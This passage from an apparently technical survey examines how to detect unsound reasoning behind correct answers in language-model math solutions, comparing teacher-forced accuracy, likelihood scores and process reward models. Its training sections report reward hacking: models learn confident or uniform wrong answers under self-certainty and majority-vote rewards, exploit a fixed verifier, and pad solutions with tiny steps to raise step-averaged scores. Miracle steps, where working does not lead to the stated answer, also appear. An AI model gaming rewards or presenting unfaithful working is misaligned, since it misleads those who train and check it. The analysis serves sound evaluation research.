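In a third group (22 issues), an invalid method happens to give the right answer. The standard example is simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by deleting the sixes. The way a question asks for its answer can also hide a mistake. In one case, a model calculated a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

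In a longer example, a process reflects a point, shifts it and reflects it again. The model had to undo six rounds, but it counted each of the three moves as a full round and so undid only two rounds. It still got the right point because the process returns any point to its starting place every two rounds. Nothing in the solution suggests that the model had noticed this pattern.

The largest group is missing conditions (34 issues), such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. These are also the mildest errors, since many competent people skip the same check when they can see that it doesn't matter. A marker who ignored them would report a noticeably lower false-positive rate.

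The last group (21 issues) is what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, where the right result appears without a derivation. In one example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets $x = -827$, and writes the correct value, $x = 73$, on the next line. Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Its solution to an AIME problem describes what to do in seven headed steps, such as "Simplify the formula", does none of it, and then gives the correct answer, 245.

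One explanation is that the model already has the answer and writes the steps around it. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the small model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive. Since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some answers during training, though they describe the evidence as correlational. An ability to guess plausible answers could also explain part of the result.

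### Following an error through a solution

A false positive must contain a point where the solution goes wrong, and often a later point where it comes right again. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave names to these points. They drew each solution as a graph in which every intermediate value depends on the values used to calculate it, and compared the model's graph with the correct one. The museum solution at the start of this section contains two of their three kinds of error:

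- A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, such as 4 × 7 = 21.
- A propagation error is a correct calculation from a wrong input. If the model had continued with 36 + 21 = 57, the total would be wrong even though the addition is right.
- A restoration error is a wrong calculation that produces the correct value, such as 36 + 21 = 64.

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, as one would expect if a single mistake makes every later step wrong. The puzzles and the list problem also had many restoration errors. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% of the right answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many multiplications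 with their results but few with all the intermediate steps. The models are old, so the 82.3% figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between local, propagation and restoration errors is still useful.

It also fits the two equation checks described earlier, from *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. An equation that fails only the cumulative check points to a propagation error, and one that fails only the anchored check points to a restoration error. If an equation fails both, the model has made a new mistake. A correct equation that doesn't follow from the one above it must have come from somewhere else, so a high rate of recovery isn't necessarily a good sign.

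The experiments in that paper suggest that false positives depend partly on how much a model writes. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations. One copy wrote only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", while another also wrote the new equation after each operation. A program then applied the operations to the original equation to check whether they led to the model's answer. For the copy that wrote only operations, they didn't in 16.6% of right answers. This share rose to as much as 35% when the researchers replaced some operations with random ones and let the model continue. For the copy that wrote every equation, it never exceeded 3%. But that copy also got fewer answers right when operations were replaced often, because it was more likely to carry a mistake forward.

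*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first wrong step in a solution. In each task, a model tracks 5 to 50 changes to the numbers in a 3 × 3 grid, the values of seven variables, or the alliances and rivalries among ten agents. The model writes out the state after each change, and a program compares it with the correct state until it finds a mismatch. If the final answer is right despite a mismatch, the program flags a false positive. This check needs no judge model, and human annotators agreed closely with the program on where the first mismatch was.

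Over 6,000 trials with five models, 14.5% of right answers followed a mismatch. The average hides large differences:

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 8% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1% | 29% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 12% | 13% |

The high figures for alliances come from very few cases, because the models rarely got these problems right. Claude's 56% is 14 of 25 right answers, and Gemini's 62% is 8 of 13. Claude's 285 right answers on the variables task are about a third of all the right answers in the study, and they lower the average. Chapra and colleagues did not test models trained specifically for reasoning.

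A mismatch can be a false alarm if a problem has several valid routes, since the program checks against only one. Chapra and colleagues checked 20 flagged solutions to the alliance task by hand and found no valid alternatives. Such false alarms can't occur in the grid task, because every operation only rearranges the numbers and can be undone, so two different grids stay different if the same correct operations are applied to both. A model that writes a wrong grid but finishes with the right one must therefore have departed from its own working at least once more, either by making a second error that cancels the first or by restoring the correct grid.

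### What a teacher-forced score could show

None of these studies used teacher-forced scores to find the errors. Guo et al. and Wang et al. relied on people, and Mang et al. relied on people and a judge model. Dziri et al., Chapra et al. and the equation study used programs that compared written steps with correct ones. We therefore have to infer what teacher-forced scores would add from how they are computed.

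The table assumes that the tester scores the model on a correct reference solution to the same problem:

| Kind of error | Example | What the score could show |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Assuming which quadratic gives the maximum | Misses where the reference proves that nothing does better |
| Errors that cancel | 38 + 26 = 64 | Misses at 36 and 28, if the model makes both slips again |
| Invalid method that works | 16/64 = 1/4 by deleting the sixes | Nothing, if the reference goes straight to 1/4 |
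| Missing condition | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out 0 | A miss, if the reference states the condition and the tester counts those tokens |
| Answer without derivation | $x = -827$, then $x = 73$ | Misses in the working, then a hit on the answer |
| Propagation error | 36 + 21 = 57 | Nothing, because the prefix has 28 |
| Restoration error | 36 + 21 = 64 | Nothing, for the same reason |

Teacher-forced accuracy is best at finding local errors. If a model can't multiply 4 by 7, it will probably get that step of the reference solution wrong, and the final answer doesn't affect the mark for that step. Errors that cancel out in free-running generation show up separately, because the tester checks each result against its own correct value.

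Invalid methods are harder to catch because the model predicts the right token for the wrong reason. For example, it might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by deleting the sixes. A more detailed reference that shows 16 and 64 both being divided by 16 might help, but a problem where the shortcut fails is a better test. Deleting the sixes from 26/64 gives 2/4, or 1/2, but the correct value is 13/32, so a model that relies on the shortcut would get it wrong.

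For a miracle step, a correct prediction of the answer isn't informative by itself. By then the prefix contains the complete correct working, so a model that reasons well and a model that has memorized the answer should both predict it correctly. Wrong predictions in the working distinguish the model that has memorized the answer. Whether a model's written steps produce its answer is a separate question, which requires experiments that change the steps.

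The choice of which tokens to score also affects whether these errors are caught. Of the 131 issues that Mang and colleagues counted, 73 were generalizations from a few cases, unproved assumptions or missing conditions. These usually involve a missing justification rather than a wrong value, so a score that counts only the results of calculations would miss most of them. To catch them, the reference has to include the justification and the tester has to score its words, but then a model may lose points for wording the same idea differently.

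Even with a full reference and a sensible choice of tokens, teacher-forced accuracy only identifies steps that the model can't take despite being given a correct prefix. These may differ from the errors in the solution that the model actually wrote, which the score doesn't check.

The quadratic problem shows how. A short proof that 17 is the maximum starts by writing the coefficients in terms of three values of the function:

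$$a = 2f(0) - 4f(\tfrac{1}{2}) + 2f(1), \qquad b = -3f(0) + 4f(\tfrac{1}{2}) - f(1), \qquad c = f(0)$$

Each value of $f$ is between −1 and 1, so $|a|$ is at most 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, $|b|$ is at most 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and $|c|$ is at most 1, which gives a total of at most 17. Once the formulas are in the prefix, the rest is easy arithmetic, and a model that guessed the answer in its own solution could predict all of it correctly. The hard part is thinking of the formulas, and the score tests this only at the few tokens where the reference introduces the idea.

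A model could score well on the reference solution under teacher forcing and still guess when it writes its own answer, or score badly and still write a sound proof by another method. A low score on certain steps is a reason to look more closely at the model's right answers to similar problems, but it doesn't show which of those answers were reached through unsound reasoning. To find out, someone has to examine the model's own solutions by reading them, checking them with a program or a judge model, or running the teacher-forced pass over them instead of the reference.

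## Scoring a solution when there is no reference to compare it with

Most problems outside benchmarks come without a reference solution. A tester can still run the teacher-forced pass, since it works on any text, including a solution that the model itself wrote. But if the model wrote that solution by greedy decoding, its token accuracy will be 100% whether the solution is right or wrong.

### Why a model can't mark its own work

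Greedy decoding adds the model's top prediction at every position. A teacher-forced pass over the resulting solution gives the same model the same prefixes, so its top predictions match the tokens already there. (Rounding can flip a near-tie between runs, but this is rare.) A model that wrote "4 × 7 = 21" in the museum problem therefore gets a hit on the 21. Its step accuracy is also 100%, however the tester splits the solution and whichever tokens count.

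Sampling removes the perfect score but not the problem. If a program drew each token in proportion to its probability, the chance of a hit at position $i$ is the chance that it drew the top token:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_i] = \max_v P(v \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

When a solution is sampled from a model and scored against that model's own top predictions, token accuracy over a long solution is roughly the average probability of the most likely token, so it measures the model's confidence. It can even penalize a correct step. Suppose that after "4 × 7 =" the model gives 21 a probability of 0.6 and 28 a probability of 0.4. If the program samples 28, the score counts it as a miss because 21 was the top prediction.

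Confidence would still be useful if models were more confident in the solutions they get right. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reason through multiple-choice questions from four collections, and computed the perplexity of each response. Perplexity had an AUROC of between 48.7% and 58.4%, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right response gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 50%. For the Llama model, it was below 50% on three of the four collections. The questions cover general knowledge, reading and science more than mathematics, but the results are discouraging for any score based on the probability a model assigns to its own words.

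The alternatives keep the teacher-forced pass and change either the model that makes the predictions or the tokens that count. They have different requirements:

| What the tester scores | What it needs besides the solution |
|---|---|
| Probability of each step under the model that wrote it | Nothing |
| Probability of the text under a stronger model | A stronger model |
| Probability of the correct answer after each step | The known answer |
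| Probability of the model's own answer after each step | A closed set of possible answers |
| Probability of a "correct" mark after each step | A model able to judge steps |

### Step likelihood under the same model

Every token in a greedy solution is a hit, but the model's probability for each token varies. For example, a model may have written 21 with a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. The minimum form of step likelihood flags the 21 in the first case but misses it in the second.

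Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, use the minimum in speculative decoding, a way of saving time in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger "target" model takes over when the proposal isn't good enough. In their system, SpecGuard, the draft model writes 16 versions of the next step and a program keeps the one most typical of the group. The program then finds the lowest log-probability of any token in that step. It also computes a grounding score from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. After rescaling both to a common range, it combines them:

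$$r_k = 0.3\,\tilde{L}_k^{\text{min}} + 0.7\,\tilde{g}_k$$

Here $\tilde{L}_k^{\text{min}}$ is the rescaled minimum and $\tilde{g}_k$ is the rescaled grounding score. A step's grounding score is the lowest value for any token in the step. If $r_k$ is at least 0.7, the draft step stays; otherwise, the target model writes the step. With these weights, a step at the bottom of the probability range passes only if its grounding score is perfect.

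The probability rule adds little on its own. With a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter target, both trained for mathematics, SpecGuard solved 85.4% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The target model alone solved 83.0%. With the probability rule but no grounding score, SpecGuard solved 83.2%, and on the harder OlympiadBench it did slightly worse than the target model alone (39.7% against 40.6%). Purohit and colleagues explain that the rule accepts high-probability steps that have no support in the problem or the earlier steps.

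These results cover only final answers, so they don't show how often SpecGuard accepted a wrong step. The paper offers a formal guarantee about accepted steps, but its proof assumes that the system rejects incorrect steps with high probability. A tester would most want to see that assumption checked against step labels.

Likelihood scores also depend heavily on how they treat extreme values. A single token with a probability of one in a million lowers a summed log-likelihood as much as about 130 tokens with a probability of 0.9. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) reports that a few such tokens often dominate the raw score, and uses a clipped version that limits how much any one token can count. The minimum rule, by contrast, counts only the lowest-scoring token.

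### Likelihood under a stronger model

A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first. If the first model gave 21 a high probability but a stronger model gives it a probability of 0.01, the step gets a low score. The tester needs a model that is better at the subject than the one that wrote the text, but doesn't need a known answer or a reference solution.

*Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) describes Chunk-Level Guided Generation, a method that uses a large model's scores to guide a small model while it writes. The small model samples 8, 16 or 32 candidate continuations, or chunks, all of the same length in tokens. The large model scores each chunk without generating any text, and a program adds the best one to the solution. The cycle repeats until the solution ends. The score of a chunk $x$ under a model $M$, written $\ell_M(x)$, is the mean form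 of step likelihood, applied to a chunk instead of a step.

One selection rule picks the chunk with the highest $\ell_{\text{large}}(x)$. The other, which they call contrastive, picks the highest $\ell_{\text{large}}(x) - \ell_{\text{small}}(x)$.

To see why the subtraction helps, suppose one candidate is "Let's work this out step by step", with a mean log-probability of −0.1 under the large model and −0.2 under the small one. Another is "Children: 4 × 7 = 28", with −0.3 and −1.2. The plain rule picks the first sentence, which is easy for both models to predict but contains no reasoning. The contrastive rule scores the candidates by the difference, 0.1 and 0.9, so it picks the calculation.

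Chegini and Feizi compared both rules with a search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model with 72 billion parameters, and chose chunk lengths so that the two methods intervened about equally often. Minerva Math is a set of 272 university-level questions:

| Small and large model | Guide | MATH, 8 candidates | MATH, 32 | Minerva, 8 | Minerva, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 32B | Process reward model | 64.2 | 69.8 | 25.0 | 32.4 |
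| | Likelihood | 60.4 | 68.2 | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| | Contrastive | 64.2 | 69.6 | 32.7 | 39.0 |
| Llama, 1B and 70B | Process reward model | 40.2 | 46.8 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| | Likelihood | 37.0 | 41.8 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| | Contrastive | 42.4 | 46.2 | 16.2 | 21.7 |

On MATH, the contrastive rule and the reward model perform almost equally well. With the Qwen pair and 32 candidates, they differ by one problem out of 500. On Minerva, the contrastive rule is clearly better, by 18 questions out of 272 in the same setting. These are strong results for a method that involves no reward-model training.

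These results are weaker evidence that likelihood detects errors. Chegini and Feizi also used the 32-billion-parameter model to rank complete solutions by mean log-probability. Accuracy on MATH fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of candidates grew, and this method often did worse than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. They attribute the failure to timing, since every candidate may already have gone wrong by the time the large model scores it. But timing doesn't explain why extra candidates would make the choice worse. A scoring method that recognized correct solutions would do at least as well with more candidates, so the large model must sometimes have given a wrong solution a higher score than a right one.

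The success with chunks more likely comes from the large model steering the small one towards what it would have written itself. When Chegini and Feizi had a 72-billion-parameter model guide a 7-billion-parameter one, average accuracy came within 0.4 points of that of the large model's own greedy solutions. This guidance is useful for solving problems, but as a score it measures agreement with the stronger model, and both familiar phrasing and correct mathematics raise it.

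The method also scores chunks of equal length rather than reasoning steps. When Chegini and Feizi used the large model to score each reasoning step in the small model's solutions, longer steps got higher scores, even though the mean already divides by length. This is probably because the first few tokens of a step settle what it will do and the rest are easier to predict, so a longer step has a larger share of easy tokens. Chunks of equal length remove this bias, but a chunk of 20 or 50 tokens can start in the middle of one calculation and end in the middle of the next. The same bias affects any comparison of natural steps by their mean log-probability.

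### The probability of the answer after each step

Another approach uses the written steps only as a prefix and scores the tokens of the final answer. The tester cuts the solution off after a step, adds the correct answer, and records how probable the model finds it. If $u_k$ is the problem together with the first $k$ steps and $y$ is the correct answer, the gain from step $k$ is

$$G_k = \log P(y \mid u_k) - \log P(y \mid u_{k-1})$$

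Suppose in the museum problem a model gives the answer 16 a probability of 0.10 at the start, then 0.15, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.99 after each of the four correct steps. The gains are 0.41, 0.69, 0.98 and 0.21. If the second step were "4 × 7 = 21" instead, the probability might drop from 0.15 to 0.05, a gain of −1.10.

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, give this idea a theoretical basis. Averaged over many problems, the gain equals the conditional mutual information between the step and the correct answer, which is the information about the answer that the step adds to the earlier text. They assume that every correct step adds information, and that once a model reaches an operation it never learned, later steps add none. To estimate the probabilities, they fine-tune a separate "supervisor" model to predict the correct answer from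 a partial solution. The method therefore needs known answers and a training run, but no step labels.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B had to compute 3*x*, 2*y* and 3*x* + 2*y* for whole numbers below 100,000. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The lowest gain correctly identified the addition as the weakest step. A classifier trained to predict whether the final answer would be right gave 0.24 at every step, apparently because the model's failures can be predicted from *x* and *y* alone. But the size of a gain doesn't measure accuracy, since 2*y* had a smaller gain than 3*x* even though the model got it right more often.

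Ton and colleagues also tested the score on PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people labelled each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, −0.011 for neutral steps and 0.058 for incorrect steps. Incorrect steps therefore made the right answer slightly more probable on average, which makes sense when a step uses the right method but contains an arithmetic error. So a positive gain doesn't show that a step is correct. With a threshold tuned on separate data, the score flagged 84% of the incorrect steps and also 37% of the correct ones.

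A simpler version has no supervisor. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, feed the partial solution and the correct answer $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to the model they are training, under teacher forcing, and call the change in the mean log-probability "step efficacy":

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid u_k, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad \Delta_k = A_k - A_{k-1}$$

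Efficacy needs only the known answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues want to train models to reason in fewer tokens, so they have to decide which steps deserve credit. They combine efficacy with a second score, which measures how much the later steps depend on the current one, according to a graph produced by another language model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with both scores solved 81.9% of the problems across four benchmarks, compared with 81.3% without efficacy and 78.3% without the dependency score. They conclude that efficacy alone can't reliably identify the steps that matter. For example, a step that sets up an equation may not help until several lines later.

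*GeneralThinker* (2026) applies the same idea to whole responses. It replaces the model's final answer with the correct one and uses the log-likelihood of that answer, given the model's reasoning, as a training reward. Two responses with wrong answers can then get different rewards if the reasoning in one makes the correct answer more likely.

All these scores share a weakness with the final-answer check. They reward any step that makes the correct answer more probable, even an unsound one, so they would reward two of the errors that step scoring is supposed to expose. The miracle step described earlier, in which a model derived $x = -827$ and then wrote $x = 73$, would probably get the largest gain in its solution because it states the correct answer. A restoration error such as 36 + 21 = 64 would also get a positive gain.

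The gains also add up to a fixed total, because the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k = \log P(y \mid u_K) - \log P(y \mid u_0)$$

If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 before the first step, the total gain across all the steps is at most 0.11, so even a good derivation scores close to zero. Mang and colleagues found that a small model could often list the correct answer among its guesses without any working, so this case may be fairly common on well-known problems.

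Yu and colleagues avoid the need for a known answer by tracking the answer that the model eventually chose. This works only if the possible answers form a closed set, such as options A to D. After each step, the tester adds the words "Final Answer:" and reads the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With $z_{k,j}$ the logit of option $j$ after step $k$, the probability of each option is

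$$p_k(j) = \frac{\exp(z_{k,j})}{\sum_{m} \exp(z_{k,m})}$$

Let $p_k^*$ be this probability for the option that the model finally gave. The best of their three scores is a weighted average that counts later steps more:

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k^*}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{\beta k / K}, \quad \beta > 0$$

On the questions where perplexity was close to guessing, this average reached an AUROC of 75.9% to 91.9%. Both scores measure confidence, so the improvement must come from where they measure it. Perplexity mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, while $p_k^*$ shows whether the reasoning was leading to the final answer throughout. When Yu and colleagues recorded only whether that answer was the most probable one at each step, instead of its probability, performance was lower on every collection.

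However, the method predicts whether the final answer is right but doesn't identify which step is wrong. A model that chooses the wrong option in its first line and sticks with it gets a high score. Yu and colleagues also warn that the method may not consistently help on tasks that require exact computation, and most competition mathematics requires it.

### Unsupervised process reward models

Instead of inferring a judgement from the probability of a step or an answer, a tester can ask for one directly and read the reply from the next-token probabilities. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, place a mark after each step of a solution, "+" for correct and "−" for incorrect, and look at how probable a language model finds each mark. Let $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ be the two probabilities after step $k$, rescaled to add up to 1. The score for the claim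 that step $j$ contains the first error is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{k<j} \log p_k^+$$

For the claim that the solution has no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_k^+$ over all the steps.

Take a museum solution whose second step is "4 × 7 = 21", and suppose that the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90 after the four steps. Turned back into probabilities, the scores are:

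| Claim | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First error in step 1 | 0.05 | 5.0% |
| First error in step 2 | 0.95 × 0.70 | 66.5% |
| First error in step 3 | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 5.7% |
| First error in step 4 | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.10 | 2.3% |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 | 20.5% |

The model correctly picks step 2. The winning score deliberately excludes steps after the first error, because it is often unclear whether a correct calculation from a wrong number should count as correct.

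Gadetsky and colleagues found that the model judges solutions better when it sees several marked solutions in one text, with the earlier ones serving as examples. However, the joint score can become very high if every solution is marked as having its first error at the same position, regardless of content, because the model continues the pattern. They correct for this, then train a process reward model to propose error positions that get a high joint score. Both the scorer and the reward model start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the training solutions come from PRM800K with the human labels removed. After training, the reward model reads one solution at a time.

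They tested it on ProcessBench, which measures how well a verifier finds the first error. It contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 language models to problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. If $e$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier picks the right step and $f$ the share of sound solutions that it accepts, the score is

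$$F_1 = \frac{2ef}{e+f}$$

A verifier that accepts everything has $f = 1$ and $e = 0$, so it scores zero. The baseline in this test uses the formula for $S(j)$ on each solution separately, with the same model and no further training:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, separate scores | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised reward model | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

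The gains are large, particularly on the two harder collections. But the average of about 48 is still low, and the baseline may understate the original model's ability. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists a ProcessBench average of 52.2 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct prompted as a critic. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but reading a single mark after each step seems to recover less than the model can find when asked for a critique.

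Rahman and colleagues get much better results without known answers by checking each solution many times. They have Qwen3-32B write 16 separate verifications of each solution, take a majority vote on every step, and train a 14-billion-parameter verifier on the outcome, which scores 67.5. When Qwen3-32B was given the correct final answer, the trained verifier scored slightly lower, 66.4. They explain that Qwen3-32B relied too much on the answer, passing flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting sound steps in solutions that didn't. The difference is small, but it fits the weakness of answer-based scores described above.

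Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a verifier can be useful without locating errors precisely. When their reward model picked the best of eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.1%. Nine reward models that did use labels or known answers scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. A perfect choice would have given 69.1%, but these scores are so close together that the test barely separates good verifiers from poor ones.

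Unsupervised process reward models, like teacher-forced accuracy, use next-token probabilities over a fixed text and need no step labels. But they use the probabilities of verdicts about the solution rather than those of the solution's own tokens, so the language model acts as a judge. Training then uses these verdicts to produce a separate verifier. Teacher-forced accuracy was meant to avoid both the judge and the verifier, and it can do so only because it compares the model's predictions with a reference solution.

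### Confidence as a training reward

A score that needs no answers would be very convenient for training, because a model could then practise on unlimited unsolved problems. One candidate is self-certainty, which Chegini and Feizi include among their baselines. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} \log\big(V \cdot P(v \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})\big)$$

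The value is zero if the model assigns the same probability to every possible next token, and it grows as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The formula does not use the correct answer.

Rahman and colleagues report results for Intuitor, a training method that uses self-certainty as the reward. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems collapsed after 150 updates, even though a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. The model had learned to give wrong answers confidently. Training had pushed it towards the situation at the start of this section, where a model's predictions match its own text perfectly whether or not the text is true.

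Rewarding agreement between several attempts failed in a similar way. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the most common of its own 16 answers. At first it improved about as quickly as a model rewarded for correct answers, but its accuracy collapsed after 150 updates, once it had learned to write the same wrong answer every time. Both rewards probably help early on because a model's most common answer is often right. But the model can raise either reward by making its answers more uniform, even when those answers are wrong.

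Scoring solutions with a separate model that doesn't change during training removes this particular route. Using the unsupervised reward model as the only reward, Gadetsky and colleagues trained two language models specialised for mathematics to the end without any sign of collapse. The smaller one scored about four points higher on average than the same model trained on correct final answers. But a third, general-purpose model learned to exploit the reward before training finished.

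Fixed verifiers also have weaknesses, some of which involve how a solution is divided into steps. When Rahman and colleagues based 40% of the reward on the share of steps their verifier marked correct, the model began to split simple operations into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39, with single additions spread over several lines. Any score that averages over steps has this weakness if the model being scored also decides where the steps begin and end.

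## Why a high score does not guarantee a correct solution

A model with exactly 100% token accuracy on a reference solution will write that solution by itself under greedy decoding. At any lower score, even 99.9%, it may write a wrong one.

### The exact relation between the two procedures

Let $f(u)$ be the model's top prediction after the prefix $u$, with a fixed rule for ties. Under teacher forcing, the prediction at position $i$ is $\hat{s}_i = f(q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$. To keep the two procedures apart, write $g_i = f(q, g_1, \ldots, g_{i-1})$ for the token that greedy decoding produces when the model runs freely. Then

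$$\hat{s}_i = s_i \text{ for all } i \le N \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad g_i = s_i \text{ for all } i \le N$$

The left-to-right direction extends the earlier single-step argument by induction. At the first position, both procedures give the model only the problem, so $g_1 = \hat{s}_1 = s_1$. Now suppose the model has freely written $s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}$. Teacher forcing supplies the same prefix, so $g_i = \hat{s}_i$, and $\hat{s}_i = s_i$ by assumption. The free text therefore matches the reference at every position. For the converse, suppose the free text matches the reference. Then the model wrote each token from the true prefix, so its teacher-forced predictions are the same tokens, and all of them are hits.

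By the same argument, if the first miss is at position $m$, the free text matches the reference through position $m-1$ and differs from it at $m$. Every later mark is for a prediction made from a prefix that the model wouldn't have produced by itself.

In the museum example, the model misses only the 28, which is the 15th of 32 tokens. When it generates the solution on its own, it writes the same first 14 tokens, then 21, and ends with the wrong change. Its 17 correct predictions after the miss were all made with the tester's 28 in the context. Another model might miss only the word "Children" because it would have written "Kids". It would also score 96.9%, and it would probably get the right answer, even though it departs from the reference six tokens earlier. A failed solution always involves at least one missed token, but the average gives the same weight to a miss that leads to a wrong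 answer and one that doesn't.

The guarantee at 100% covers only the tokens in the reference. Unless the tester also scores the end-of-text token, a model can write a perfect solution and then continue with nonsense. The guarantee also requires greedy decoding. With sampling, the chance of reproducing the reference is the product of the token probabilities. A model that gives each of the 32 museum tokens a probability of 0.9 has a token accuracy of 100% but reproduces the solution only 3.4% of the time. Many of the other samples would be harmless rewordings, but some could be wrong.

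The encouraging results from learning theory assume a predictor that makes no next-token errors on the training solutions. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) explains that, in the framework of *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), learning to reach correct final answers reduces to finding such a predictor. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified transformer, the number of training solutions this takes grows only with the logarithm of their length. The open models in the Putnam test, by contrast, all missed more than a fifth of the tokens.

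### Many good steps in a row

For steps, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gets step $k$ right when all the earlier steps are right. The chance of getting all $K$ steps right is

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K$$

If every step has the same probability $p$, this is $p^K$. A model that takes each step correctly 95% of the time gets through 20 steps with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around to find the length at which success drops to a chosen rate $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln p$:

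| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps until success drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

A model with 99.9% accuracy can complete solutions about ten times as long as a model with 99% accuracy can, although their scores differ by less than one percentage point. This is a reason to report misses per thousand steps for strong models, since that makes small differences easier to see.

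The formula $p^K$ assumes that all steps are equally hard and that misses are independent. Step accuracy alone can't confirm either assumption. At 95% accuracy on 20-step solutions, the model misses one step per solution on average. Its success rate is 0% if every solution contains exactly one miss, and 95% if all the misses fall in one solution out of 20. Any rate in between is also possible, and 36% is only the figure for independent misses that are equally likely at every step. A tester can narrow the range by also reporting the share of solutions without a miss.

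The product can also underestimate how often the final answer is correct. A model that makes a mistake may later correct it, and a model that departs from the reference may be following another valid route. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan state the token version of the rule, $p^n$, only for problems with a unique correct response. In ordinary prose, many missed tokens are differences in wording.

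Finally, teacher forcing estimates each $p_k$ from correct steps that the model did not write, and the model might do better after correct steps of its own. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compares a small student model's predictions on two kinds of text, and reports that the student was significantly less confident on reasoning written by its larger teacher and struggled to reproduce the exact steps. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a similar effect outside mathematics. Two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continued a list of 64 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. Their first continuations were biased, but the bias shrank once they were continuing from numbers they had generated themselves.

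### How a correct prefix gives later tokens away

A correct prefix can also make the remaining steps far easier than they would be in free-running generation. The clearest example is the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed in 2024. Several paths lead outwards from a central node. The model sees a shuffled list of all the links, the centre, and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the nodes from the centre to the goal. The only decision is which path to take, which a person would work out by tracing back from the goal. After that, each node has a single outward link, so the model can look up the next node in the list.

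Under teacher forcing, the tester reveals the right path as soon as the model predicts its first node, even if the prediction is wrong. The model can then get every later node right by looking up one link at a time, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

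Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large, a smaller transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 of these graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the goal about as often as picking a path at random would. To check for the shortcut, they started each model on a random path. On most graphs, the model followed that path to the end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

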